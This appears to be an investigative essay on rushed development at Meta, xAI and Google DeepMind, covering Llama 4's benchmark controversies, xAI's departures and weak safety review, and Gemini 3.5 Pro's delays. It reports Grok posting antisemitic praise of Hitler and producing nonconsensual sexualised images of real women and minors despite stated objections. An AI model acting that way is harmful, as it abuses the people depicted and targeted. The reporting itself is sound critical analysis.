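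They could examine the model itself, since Meta had published the weights. One method is to write new questions of the same difficulty, on which the model in the example above would score about 60%. With 1,000 new questions, a drop of 7 points would be too large to put down to chance, but with only 100 it could easily be chance. Matching the difficulty is the hard part. Testers can also reword the old questions or reorder the answer choices, which tends to lower the score of a model that has memorised them. Or they can give the model the first half of a question and see if it completes it word for word.

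Such tests can show that a model has seen a benchmark, but proving that someone deliberately trained it on the questions would take Meta's records of the post-training data or an identifiable witness.

Llama 4 mostly did poorly on tests from outside Meta. Maverick scored 16% when a user ran it on the 225 coding tasks of the aider polyglot benchmark. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens on a test of long stories by the website Fiction.live, against 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contamination could explain decent scores on well-known tests and bad ones elsewhere, but so could weakness in coding and long texts. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* was more favorable, ranking the model 15th of the 101 it was tracking at the time of release.

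Scores can also change because of how answers are graded. Artificial Analysis at first marked some of Scout's multiple-choice answers wrong because of their wording. When it began to accept "The best answer is A", Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43, a 7-point gain equal to the whole effect of contamination in the example.

Contamination has also happened by accident in better-run projects. According to Patel and colleagues, OpenAI researchers measured GPT-4.5's progress during training on the company's internal code, which they believed the model had never seen. The results looked very promising until the team realised, partway through the run, that staff had copied parts of that code from public sources and the model was reproducing them from memory.

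### The other Maverick on LMArena

The better-documented complaint concerns LMArena, a website that runs a ranking called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types in a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them. A developer can tune a model to please voters, even though the ranking has no answer key that could leak.

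Meta's launch announcement reported an LMArena score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", according to the text reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Even readers who noticed this could not tell how far that version differed from the one they could download. The experimental version's answers were long, elaborately formatted and full of emojis. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, using what it calls style control, this version dropped to fifth place with a score of 1307.

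After complaints, LMArena tested the version that Meta had released, which was in 32nd place by 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time. The fall of thirty places somewhat exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the list had nearly equal scores.

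Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called the advertised results "fake", though he found the ordinary Maverick "quite smart". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also changed its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the existing rules had not forbidden customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

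Meta's spokesperson replied that the company often tests different versions. Zuckerberg was more candid on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast a few weeks later. In the passage Willison transcribed, he said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of the ranking, and that the released model had "no tuning for that at all". He offered this as a reason to distrust such rankings, but it was also a reason for Meta to leave the score out of its launch announcement.

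*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before launching Llama 4, and another 16 on LMArena's separate vision ranking. Google tested the second-highest number, ten. LMArena allowed developers to test variants privately and publish only the score they liked best.

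Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation behind LMArena, objected that a gap of this size is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who can keep only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

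The two sides disagree about how much testing multiple variants raises a model's score. The paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. Cohere competes on the ranking and Arena runs it, so neither is neutral.

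The dispute matters less for Llama 4 than it might seem. Fresh votes can correct a lucky score only if they are for the model people use, and Meta released a different model from the one voters scored. The main distortion came from tuning one model for voters and advertising its score beside another.

This departed from the common practice of reporting scores for the released model, so Meta did weaken its benchmarking. But there is little sign that it did so to save time. Building and testing 27 variants is extra work, and the wish to appear ahead of DeepSeek and Google explains Meta's approach better than a deadline does.

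### LeCun's interview

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

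LeCun's remarks support the LMArena complaint and may extend it to other tests. Zuckerberg had spoken only of a version tuned for LMArena, whereas LeCun spoke of "different models for different benchmarks". Fortune (2026) likewise wrote that Meta had admitted to using unreleased versions, each tuned for specific tasks. Using several models in this way makes a product look better than it is, but it doesn't require training on the test questions. In the quoted remarks, LeCun did not mention test data in training, a deadline or the anonymous post.

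LeCun may also have been repeating what colleagues told him, since he had said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He left on poor terms with the new management, and he considers large language models a dead end. On the other hand, he had been one of Meta's most senior scientists, and "a little bit" is milder wording than someone seeking revenge would use.

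### Why the models were weak

Finviz reported from Davos in early 2026 that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had called Llama 4 a "disappointment" that lacked a clear focus. In July 2025, Patel and colleagues had given a much more detailed explanation, blaming a series of mistakes in training Behemoth, the planned flagship, which was partly used to train Scout and Maverick. They don't identify their sources for much of this and present the causes as their own belief, but their account is specific and fits the test results fairly well.

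Patel and colleagues begin with attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each token to the ones before it. In standard attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Meta reduced this computation by dividing text into blocks of fixed size, so that in most layers a token at the start of a block could not draw on anything earlier. A few layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think they were not enough, and that a model reasoning in writing over several pages would lose track of its earlier steps. They add that Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed this problem.

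Another mistake was in how Behemoth assigned tokens to experts. Behemoth was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, called "experts". In most such models, a router picks the best experts for each token, which can overload some experts. Meta began with the reverse method, in which the router picks a quota of tokens for each expert. This spreads the load evenly and uses the chips well, but some tokens get several experts and others too few. It also works better in training, when the router might have 128,000 tokens to choose from in one pass, than in use, when the model produces one token at a time. Meta changed methods partway through training, and according to Patel and colleagues the result was meaningfully worse than if it had used the usual method throughout.

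Meta also switched partway through the run from public collections of web pages to data from its own web crawler. The new data was potentially better, but the team had never processed it at that scale and struggled to clean it and remove duplicates. If the same data went into Scout and Maverick, test questions could easily have slipped in without anyone suggesting that they be added.

The strongest evidence for a shortcut concerns the preliminary experiments. According to Patel and colleagues, the team put some design choices into the model without proper ablations (small trial runs). Such tests are common practice, and skipping them probably contributed to the failure. Patel and colleagues attribute the lapse to competing research directions and a lack of leadership to choose between them. Pressure to catch up with DeepSeek may have made it worse, but they do not connect the lapse to a launch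 date.

Scale may have been a problem too. Technical notes on the same LessWrong page as the review estimate Behemoth's training computation using the standard rule of six operations per active parameter per token. With 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the total is about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only 35% more than the largest Llama 3. The notes put GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at around six times as much. Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters, used less than a twentieth of Behemoth's total. A model trained with so little computation could easily disappoint even without deadline pressure.

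Meta never released Behemoth, although it had claimed at the April launch that the model beat GPT-4.5 on science and mathematics benchmarks. According to the Wall Street Journal report, Meta postponed the release to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve the model. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) also summarised that report and noted that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Lockwood's technical notes on Llama 4 record that Meta finally abandoned the model because of poor performance.

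Meta missed its internal target for Behemoth, its most important model, and accepted the embarrassment. Holding Behemoth back doesn't rule out that the team that trained Maverick used test data, but it does suggest that "release something by the end of April" was not an absolute order.

### Who left, and when

The poster seems to have meant Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, when claiming that the company's vice president of AI had resigned over the cheating. Pineau announced on 1 April, four days before the launch, that she would leave at the end of May. She wrote that it was time "to create space for others to pursue the work" in a post quoted in Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025), an Associated Press report.

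The date alone does not show whether Pineau resigned over Llama 4, because any cheating would have happened before the launch and she could have known about it. Her job and her conduct are better evidence that she did not. She ran FAIR, Meta's long-standing research laboratory, while a separate organisation built Llama 4. She thanked her managers with "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude" and then promoted the new models on the weekend of their release, which someone resigning in protest over them would be unlikely to do.

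Critics also pointed to departures from the original Llama team, but most of these came too early for the Llama 4 deadline to have caused them. By May 2025, 11 of the 14 people credited on the 2023 paper that introduced Llama had left Meta, according to a Business Insider count cited in *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* (Johnivan, 2025). More than half of the 14 had left within months of the paper's publication, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Several joined or founded rival companies, including Mistral and Anthropic, which could offer them money and a fresh start.

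These departures may still have contributed to Llama 4's problems, rather than resulting from them. FAIR built the first Llama and the generative AI organisation built all the later ones, so the work was already moving to different people. Meta also lost most of the original authors, and with them experience of large training runs. Patel and colleagues describe the kind of errors that experienced people might have prevented. The anonymous poster linked two resignations, Pineau's and their own, to the alleged cheating. What is known about Pineau's resignation counts against that claim, and nobody has verified the poster's.

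### The reorganisation

Zuckerberg responded to the failure by bringing in new leaders. In June 2025, according to Gergely in the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Meta paid $14.8 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI strategy. Patel and colleagues thought the purchase would address two of Llama 4's weaknesses, because Scale knew about data and had a lab that designed evaluations. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other rivals for a new superintelligence team.

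Meta's older AI groups lost influence, and in October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. The next month Tian Yuandong, a former research director at FAIR, said that a shortage of computing power had set teams against each other as language models became the priority (The Star, *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher*, 2025). LeCun left to start his own company. By July 2026 Fortune (2026) was calling the executive who had denied training on test sets a "former" Meta executive.

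Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, a year after its predecessor, Llama 4. In Meta's published benchmarks, it competed with the leading models on many tasks but did not beat them across the board. Fortune reported that Meta seemed to be back in the race if independent experts could reproduce the results, and reminded readers what had happened with Llama 4's benchmark results.

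## xAI's rush to catch up and the loss of its founding team

Elon Musk launched xAI in March 2023 with eleven cofounders, when OpenAI already had ChatGPT and years of experience with large models. By the end of March 2026, all eleven had left. Musk, xAI's chief executive, argued for speed in front of his staff, whereas the main evidence of deadline pressure at Meta was an anonymous forum post.

### Musk's case for speed

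xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, after a few months of development and only two months of training. It then built computing capacity very quickly. By the company's own account, it had the first 100,000 chips of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, running in 122 days in 2024. The cluster later grew to more than 200,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

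The phrase "extremely hardcore", often applied to xAI, comes from an email Musk sent to Twitter's staff in November 2022, demanding long hours at high intensity. xAI merged with Twitter, by then called X, in March 2025. Accounts of xAI suggest a similar culture. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that Musk had been a constant presence at its offices since May 2025 and sometimes slept there. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Tech-Bro Grudge Is Driving His Company Into Turmoil*, which summarised a Financial Times investigation, attributed departures to punishing hours and sudden changes of plan, and said the rivalry with OpenAI's Sam Altman had made the workload worse. Neither article gives a figure for weekly hours.

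Musk explained his reasoning at a staff meeting on 11 February 2026 and posted the recording on X. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader."

A lab that trails by 10 points on some measure of ability, and gains 5 points a month while its rival gains 3, will draw level in five months, however late it started. But the lab has to gain ability faster, which is different from releasing models more often. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), an article in The Verge, quotes a former employee who complained that xAI had been "iterating really fast" but had never made a big advance over what OpenAI or Anthropic had released.

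Musk's argument also leaves open how a lab should gain speed. xAI bought many chips, which saves time without weakening any test, but former staff say it also went without review.

### Eleven departures in under two years

The dates below come from The Next Web and two Fortune articles, *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) and *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

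| Left | Cofounder | Role or background |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Kyle Kosic | Oversaw infrastructure |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | Formerly at Google |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | Formerly at Microsoft |
| 9 February 2026 | Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team |
| 10 February 2026 | Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety |
| By mid-March 2026 | Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard, a project to automate office work |
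| March 2026 | Zihang Dai | Researcher |
| March 2026 | Guodong Zhang | Engineer |
| March 2026 | Manuel Kroiss | Led pre-training |
| 27 March 2026 | Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" |

News reports in mid-February counted Musk as a twelfth founder and so said that half the founding team had left. At least 11 engineers also announced their departure around the same time as Wu and Ba, according to the TechCrunch article *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, and the company had lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering within a year.

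### The reasons people gave, and the reasons others gave for them

Reports of exhaustion come mostly from unnamed people. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk hit by exodus of senior staff over burnout and politics* (2025) carried the Financial Times investigation, which drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees of Musk's companies. It found that more people were quitting from burnout or disillusion, but also that many had left happily after long service. In March 2026, The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* said insiders attributed the latest losses to burnout and Musk's management style. Of the cofounders, Yang came closest to citing burnout. He left over his health, but Nolan does not connect Yang's health with his hours.

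The claim that Musk demanded too much also comes from unnamed staff. Some complained to the Financial Times about unrealistic expectations for technical progress, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* reported that the Financial Times had also linked Ba's resignation to tension over demands for a better model. In public, Ba thanked Musk, promised to remain "a friend of the team" and wrote that it was time to "recalibrate" his view of the big picture. He did not mention any such tension, and Wu wrote only about his next chapter.

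Both of The Verge's anonymous sources were frustrated that xAI was always catching up. One said xAI couldn't beat OpenAI by copying what OpenAI had done a year earlier. Vahid Kazemi, who had also left, made a related complaint under his own name, writing that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring". His complaint was about the whole industry rather than xAI's position in it.

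Better prospects elsewhere are easier to confirm as a reason for leaving. Kosic went to OpenAI, Babuschkin started a venture capital firm, and several former employees announced start-ups. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had just bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, so staff with shares could more easily afford to leave. They also had a financial reason to leave politely, because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026) noted that none of the first six cofounders to leave had expressed hostility.

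Musk indicated that he had removed some of them, writing that reorganising xAI to "improve speed of execution" had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He named no one. At the staff meeting he said that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, according to a Reuters report by Babu and Hu. A Financial Times headline in March, reproduced in FeedBagel's *Elon Musk's xAI faces internal turmoil and leadership changes*, said Musk was pushing out more founders as the company's coding work faltered. Value the Markets' *Elon Musk Restructures xAI Amid Key Departures and Upcoming IPO*, a weaker source, said Zhang resigned after Musk traced coding problems to his area.

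A resignation over excessive demands is evidence that the pressure was hard to bear, whereas a dismissal by Musk for slow progress mainly shows that he was impatient. xAI's weak position could have led to both. None of the cofounders' public statements quoted in these reports mentions a skipped test or unsafe release, so their exits are much better evidence of strain and disappointment than of protest over safety.

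In March, Musk went further and said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He sent in managers from Tesla and SpaceX to audit its teams, admitted that Grok was behind in coding, and apologised to talented applicants whom xAI had turned away. He did not blame the pace of work, but he was redoing much of what xAI had built in a hurry over three years, a month after telling staff that speed decides who leads.

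### Missing review and a tiny safety team

The two former employees who spoke to The Verge made the most direct claims of shortcuts. One said that engineers put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. The other said xAI had let its safety team go and kept little beyond basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. Staff often used a company-wide group chat that included Musk to decide what to release.

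Releasing changes without review departs from common practice and saves time, so it fits the definition of a shortcut fairly well. But neither man described a test that xAI dropped to meet a particular date. The source who described the lack of review also said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. If so, xAI would have done little safety work even on a relaxed schedule.

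The two anonymous sources' accounts don't match exactly, since one mentioned basic filters and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever". Other reporting supports the general picture. heise online's *Media report*, which relays the Washington Post's investigation, put the safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, compared with several dozen at OpenAI and other competitors. Musk responded to the criticism by saying that "everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026). Shared responsibility can work where every engineer has the time and authority to stop a release, but it is less reassuring at a company where, as one of The Verge's sources put it, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

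### Late safety documents

xAI published a draft of its safety policy, the Risk Management Framework, in February 2025 and said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the new version in August. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it placed no limits on the Grok models then in use.

xAI was also late to publish the model card for Grok 4, the company's equivalent of a system card. It came out more than a month after the model's release on 9 July 2025 and covered misuse, tendencies such as dishonesty, and dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon after the launch that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If he was right, xAI delayed only the publication, which is a lesser fault than delaying the tests, but nobody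 outside the company could check his claim during those weeks.

Haste explains this delay better than ideology does. Musk's dislike of restrictions on what Grok may say doesn't obviously explain why xAI published a card in August instead of July. A handful of safety staff facing a launch date, however, could easily have fallen behind on the paperwork. Norman Mu, who led one of the safety teams, later listed the company's first model cards and its framework among his team's achievements. xAI was building its safety process while already releasing models near the frontier.

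### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI went ahead with the Grok 4 launch the day after Grok's account on X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted that Musk and his team didn't mention the episode in their hour-long presentation, but promised a coding model for August, an agent for September and a video generator for October. Musk said separately that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem.

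xAI gave a fuller explanation in an apology on 12 July. It blamed an update to the software around the bot, live for 16 hours, and not the underlying model. The instructions in use told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. When extremists wrote to it, Grok therefore answered in kind.

Someone at xAI had chosen those words, which fit Musk's wish for a less restrained chatbot. Two days before the posts, the company had also told Grok in its published instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI wanted a looser tone, but it surely did not intend Grok to praise Hitler on the eve of a major launch. Testing the new instructions on a few hundred recent posts would have taken only hours and might well have exposed the problem.

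xAI had already promised better checks. In May 2025, after Grok began to raise "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company said that someone had bypassed its review of prompt changes, and promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. If the July update also escaped review, xAI took a shortcut by its own standards. If reviewers approved it, they made a bad decision. The apology does not settle which, and nothing links the update to the launch date of Grok 4, a different model from the one that wrote the posts.

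### The sexualised images of January 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and the bot posted the results publicly. TechCrunch put the total at more than a million sexualised images, including deepfakes of real women and minors. The images of minors broke xAI's acceptable use policy. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", according to The Independent.

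The evidence for a deliberate choice is much stronger here than in July. The Washington Post reported that staff had worked to train Grok for sexual conversations, while Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend with the chatbot. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. In a report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station, a person with knowledge of xAI said that Musk had been "really unhappy" at a meeting a few weeks before the scandal about restrictions on the image generator.

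Around the time of that meeting, three members of the safety staff announced that they were leaving. They were Mu, Alex Chen and Vincent Stark, who was the head of product safety. The timing suggests that the departures may have been connected to the meeting, but Mu called leading the team a "great privilege" and did not complain about Musk in the part of the farewell that news sites quoted. The announcements also don't confirm the claim that xAI had let the team go, since people may post a public farewell whether they resigned or were dismissed.

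Competition may have contributed, since Musk wanted Grok to be more popular. During the scandal, the app rose to sixth among free apps in Apple's US App Store. Two or three safety specialists could not have examined every new feature closely. But xAI's managers had heard the warnings, so more testing time would mostly have confirmed a risk they already knew about. None of these reports mentions a deadline that prevented xAI from adding limits.

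xAI's response also suggests that the problem went beyond a rushed launch. X restricted Grok's public image features in January, yet Reuters found weeks later that the chatbot still made sexualised images in private. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves or colleagues, fully clothed, and Grok continued to produce sexualised versions even after they warned that the subjects did not consent, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026). Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) had meanwhile rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". On 3 February, French authorities searched X's Paris offices as part of an investigation into illegal content, according to *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026).

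### Did the speed pay?

xAI first reached the top with most of its founders still in place. In July 2025 Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4 a score of 73 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Notebookcheck. Nine of the eleven cofounders were still at the company.

The lead did not last. By April 2026, after the last cofounder had left, Grok 4.3 scored only 38 on a later version of the index, which is not comparable with the 2025 scores. The company recovered quickly under its new organisation, now a division of SpaceX called SpaceXAI. Grok 4.5 scored 54 in early July, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). On 12 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's models.

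Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was three times the size of its predecessor and that its training included data from Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion. On one test its accuracy rose from 35% to 52%, but its hallucination rate, which measures how often it answers wrongly when it should admit ignorance, rose from 25% to 54%. Artificial Analysis considers this pattern common in larger models, so it is weak evidence of rushed training.

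Musk wanted to go even faster. In June he announced that the company would release a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive within three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". In early September he said the release was about ten days away, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

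By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, three weeks after Grok 4.6 matched Astra's predecessor. In late November, Grok 4.7 scored 35 on a newer, harder version of the index and Grok 4.6 scored 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 that month.

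## Google DeepMind's missed dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro

In May 2026 Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, the following month. It missed that date and another in July, and it never released the model. Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, let its date pass while its engineers worked long hours to catch up with rivals. OpenAI, by contrast, had met its date for GPT-4o by compressing the tests.

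### From the May promise to Gemini 4

Google's chief executive told the company's developer conference on 19 May that the past year had been "a period of relentless shipping" (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). That day Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. In the announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, Google wrote that its staff were already using 3.5 Pro and that it looked forward to "rolling it out next month".

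Google had not released Gemini 3.5 Pro by the end of June. Late that month, it changed the data it used to train Gemini, hoping to improve the model's coding, but the results fell short of expectations, according to a Bloomberg report that Babu summarised for Reuters on 16 July. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 3% after Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind.

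Google also missed a date in mid-July, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune investigation, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Nolan counted three missed deadlines but gave dates for only two. The third may have been the May conference. Many people had expected the upgrade there, according to The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*.

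On 21 July Google released three smaller models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, and announced that it had started pre-training Gemini 4. It no longer named a month for 3.5 Pro, promising it only "as soon as it's ready" (Google, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*). Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August (Axios, *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*, 2026) and 3.8 Flash on 2 September, its fourth Flash model in 106 days (Shao, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon".

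During these delays, on 5 August, Demis Hassabis, who had cofounded DeepMind and run it ever since, stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports directly to Pichai.

On 30 September, Google gave its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Mills (2026) wrote in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Gemini 3.5 Pro "never came out". Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and released another version, Carbon, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

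### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late

Ten current and former employees told Bloomberg that the model had fallen short of Google's internal goals for coding. Three DeepMind engineers gave Nolan the same explanation. One of them said the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, its rivals were building coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. The engineer said that by the time a company notices such a gap, months have passed and the matter "becomes political".

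Bloomberg's sources described some of those politics. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were competing to build coding tools. Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, pushed for faster progress, but some engineers believed people should still write important code. Staff who wanted to use AI in their own work often ran out of computing capacity. The Next Web reported that Google later put Kavukcuoglu in charge of uniting its internal coding tools and formed a new DeepMind team to work on the problem.

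The model's size made mistakes slower to correct. Flash models take less computing power to modify than Pro models, so several teams could try different changes at once, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Shao. Google discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash, and a slightly better model at a higher price would have had few obvious customers. Every new Flash model made that standard harder to meet. By September, Gemini 3.8 Flash was passing about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, a test of changes to existing software, which matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at a fifth of the cost per task.

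Google acknowledged its weakness in coding but did not accept that it had stalled. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models". In late July, Pichai said that coding needed to improve and that Google was putting much of its computing power into being at the frontier when Gemini 4 came out (9to5Google, 2026).

### Sixty-hour weeks

One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan had been "pushing 60-hour weeks for quite a long time". The engineer said that people were working so hard "because it is a race", but that constant crunch usually works badly and people burn out. The 60-hour figure comes from one person, so it is poor evidence of typical hours at DeepMind. All four of Nolan's sources, three current engineers and one former employee, said that the technical difficulties and the feeling of having to catch up for the second time in under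 five years had damaged morale.

Brin had also recommended 60-hour weeks, in a memo to staff working on Gemini that The New York Times reported on in February 2025. He called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity, advised staff to be in the office at least every weekday, and warned that working much longer could lead to burnout. The memo gave advice rather than setting a rule, and the engineer did not mention it. But the engineer's complaint about "telling people to work 60-hour weeks constantly" suggests that at least some staff felt they had little choice.

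Nine months after the memo, Google released Gemini 3, which beat its rivals and prompted OpenAI's "code red". If Gemini staff were already working the long hours Brin advised, they did so before a success as well as a failure, so long hours alone can't explain the failure.

The engineers said that Google neglected coding, its models fell behind, and staff then worked long hours to catch up. By their account, a bad choice of priorities in 2025 led to both the delay and the exhaustion. This is almost the reverse of what critics of deadline pressure usually assume, which is that a company sets a date, its staff work long hours to meet it, and the quality of the work suffers.

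Exhaustion may then have prolonged the delay. Half a dozen current and former employees said that poor morale was contributing to late releases, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Some blamed Google's work for the US military, and others blamed the feeling of being a step behind. None gave an example of a task that took longer because people were tired or discouraged, so the size of this effect is unknown.

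Google disputed that morale was holding its models back. It told Axios that attrition among its AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI role accepted. On burnout, Google told Nolan that competition in AI was fierce, and cited researchers who had spoken enthusiastically in public about their jobs.

The attrition figure is useful evidence against a mass departure from Google. It is less useful for judging burnout, because tired people often stay, especially if they are waiting for large bonuses. It also counts the loss of a project leader the same as that of a new recruit, and the period it covers ends before the August departures.

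### The departures and the reasons reported

Two of Google's best-known researchers left in one week in June, the month when Google had promised to release 3.5 Pro. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, went to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, joined Anthropic too. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on the day Hassabis stepped back, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to found a start-up called Discovery Loop.

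Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the wave of exits. Rivals with plenty of cash were making aggressive offers, and some engineers wanted to join a private lab before it went public, because early shares can rise enormously in value at that point. Alphabet has been public since 2004, so its shares offer no such prospect. Google responded with large retention and equity bonuses for some staff.

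Both of those reasons would have applied even if 3.5 Pro had arrived on time. Employees also mentioned frustration at being behind, which is more closely connected to the delay. Former employees told Bloomberg that this frustration was driving people to Anthropic and other labs. But these explanations come from colleagues, and neither report quotes Shazeer or Jumper on his own motives. Researchers commonly move between labs across the industry, as Google said in its reply to Nolan.

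Dean's group left on good terms with the company. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and that Google Cloud supplies its computing power. The start-up aims to use AI to automatically solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. 肖 suggests that DeepMind had less room for such research once Pichai wanted it to concentrate on Gemini's weaknesses. If so, the pressure to catch up was an indirect cause of the departures, but this is 肖's interpretation and not a reason Dean gave.

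Separately, Google signed a contract with the US Defense Department in April that allows the department to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and in May a group of DeepMind's London staff began trying to form a union. Anonymous sources told Axios that the deal came up often in exit interviews. Google denied that large numbers of people were leaving over it.

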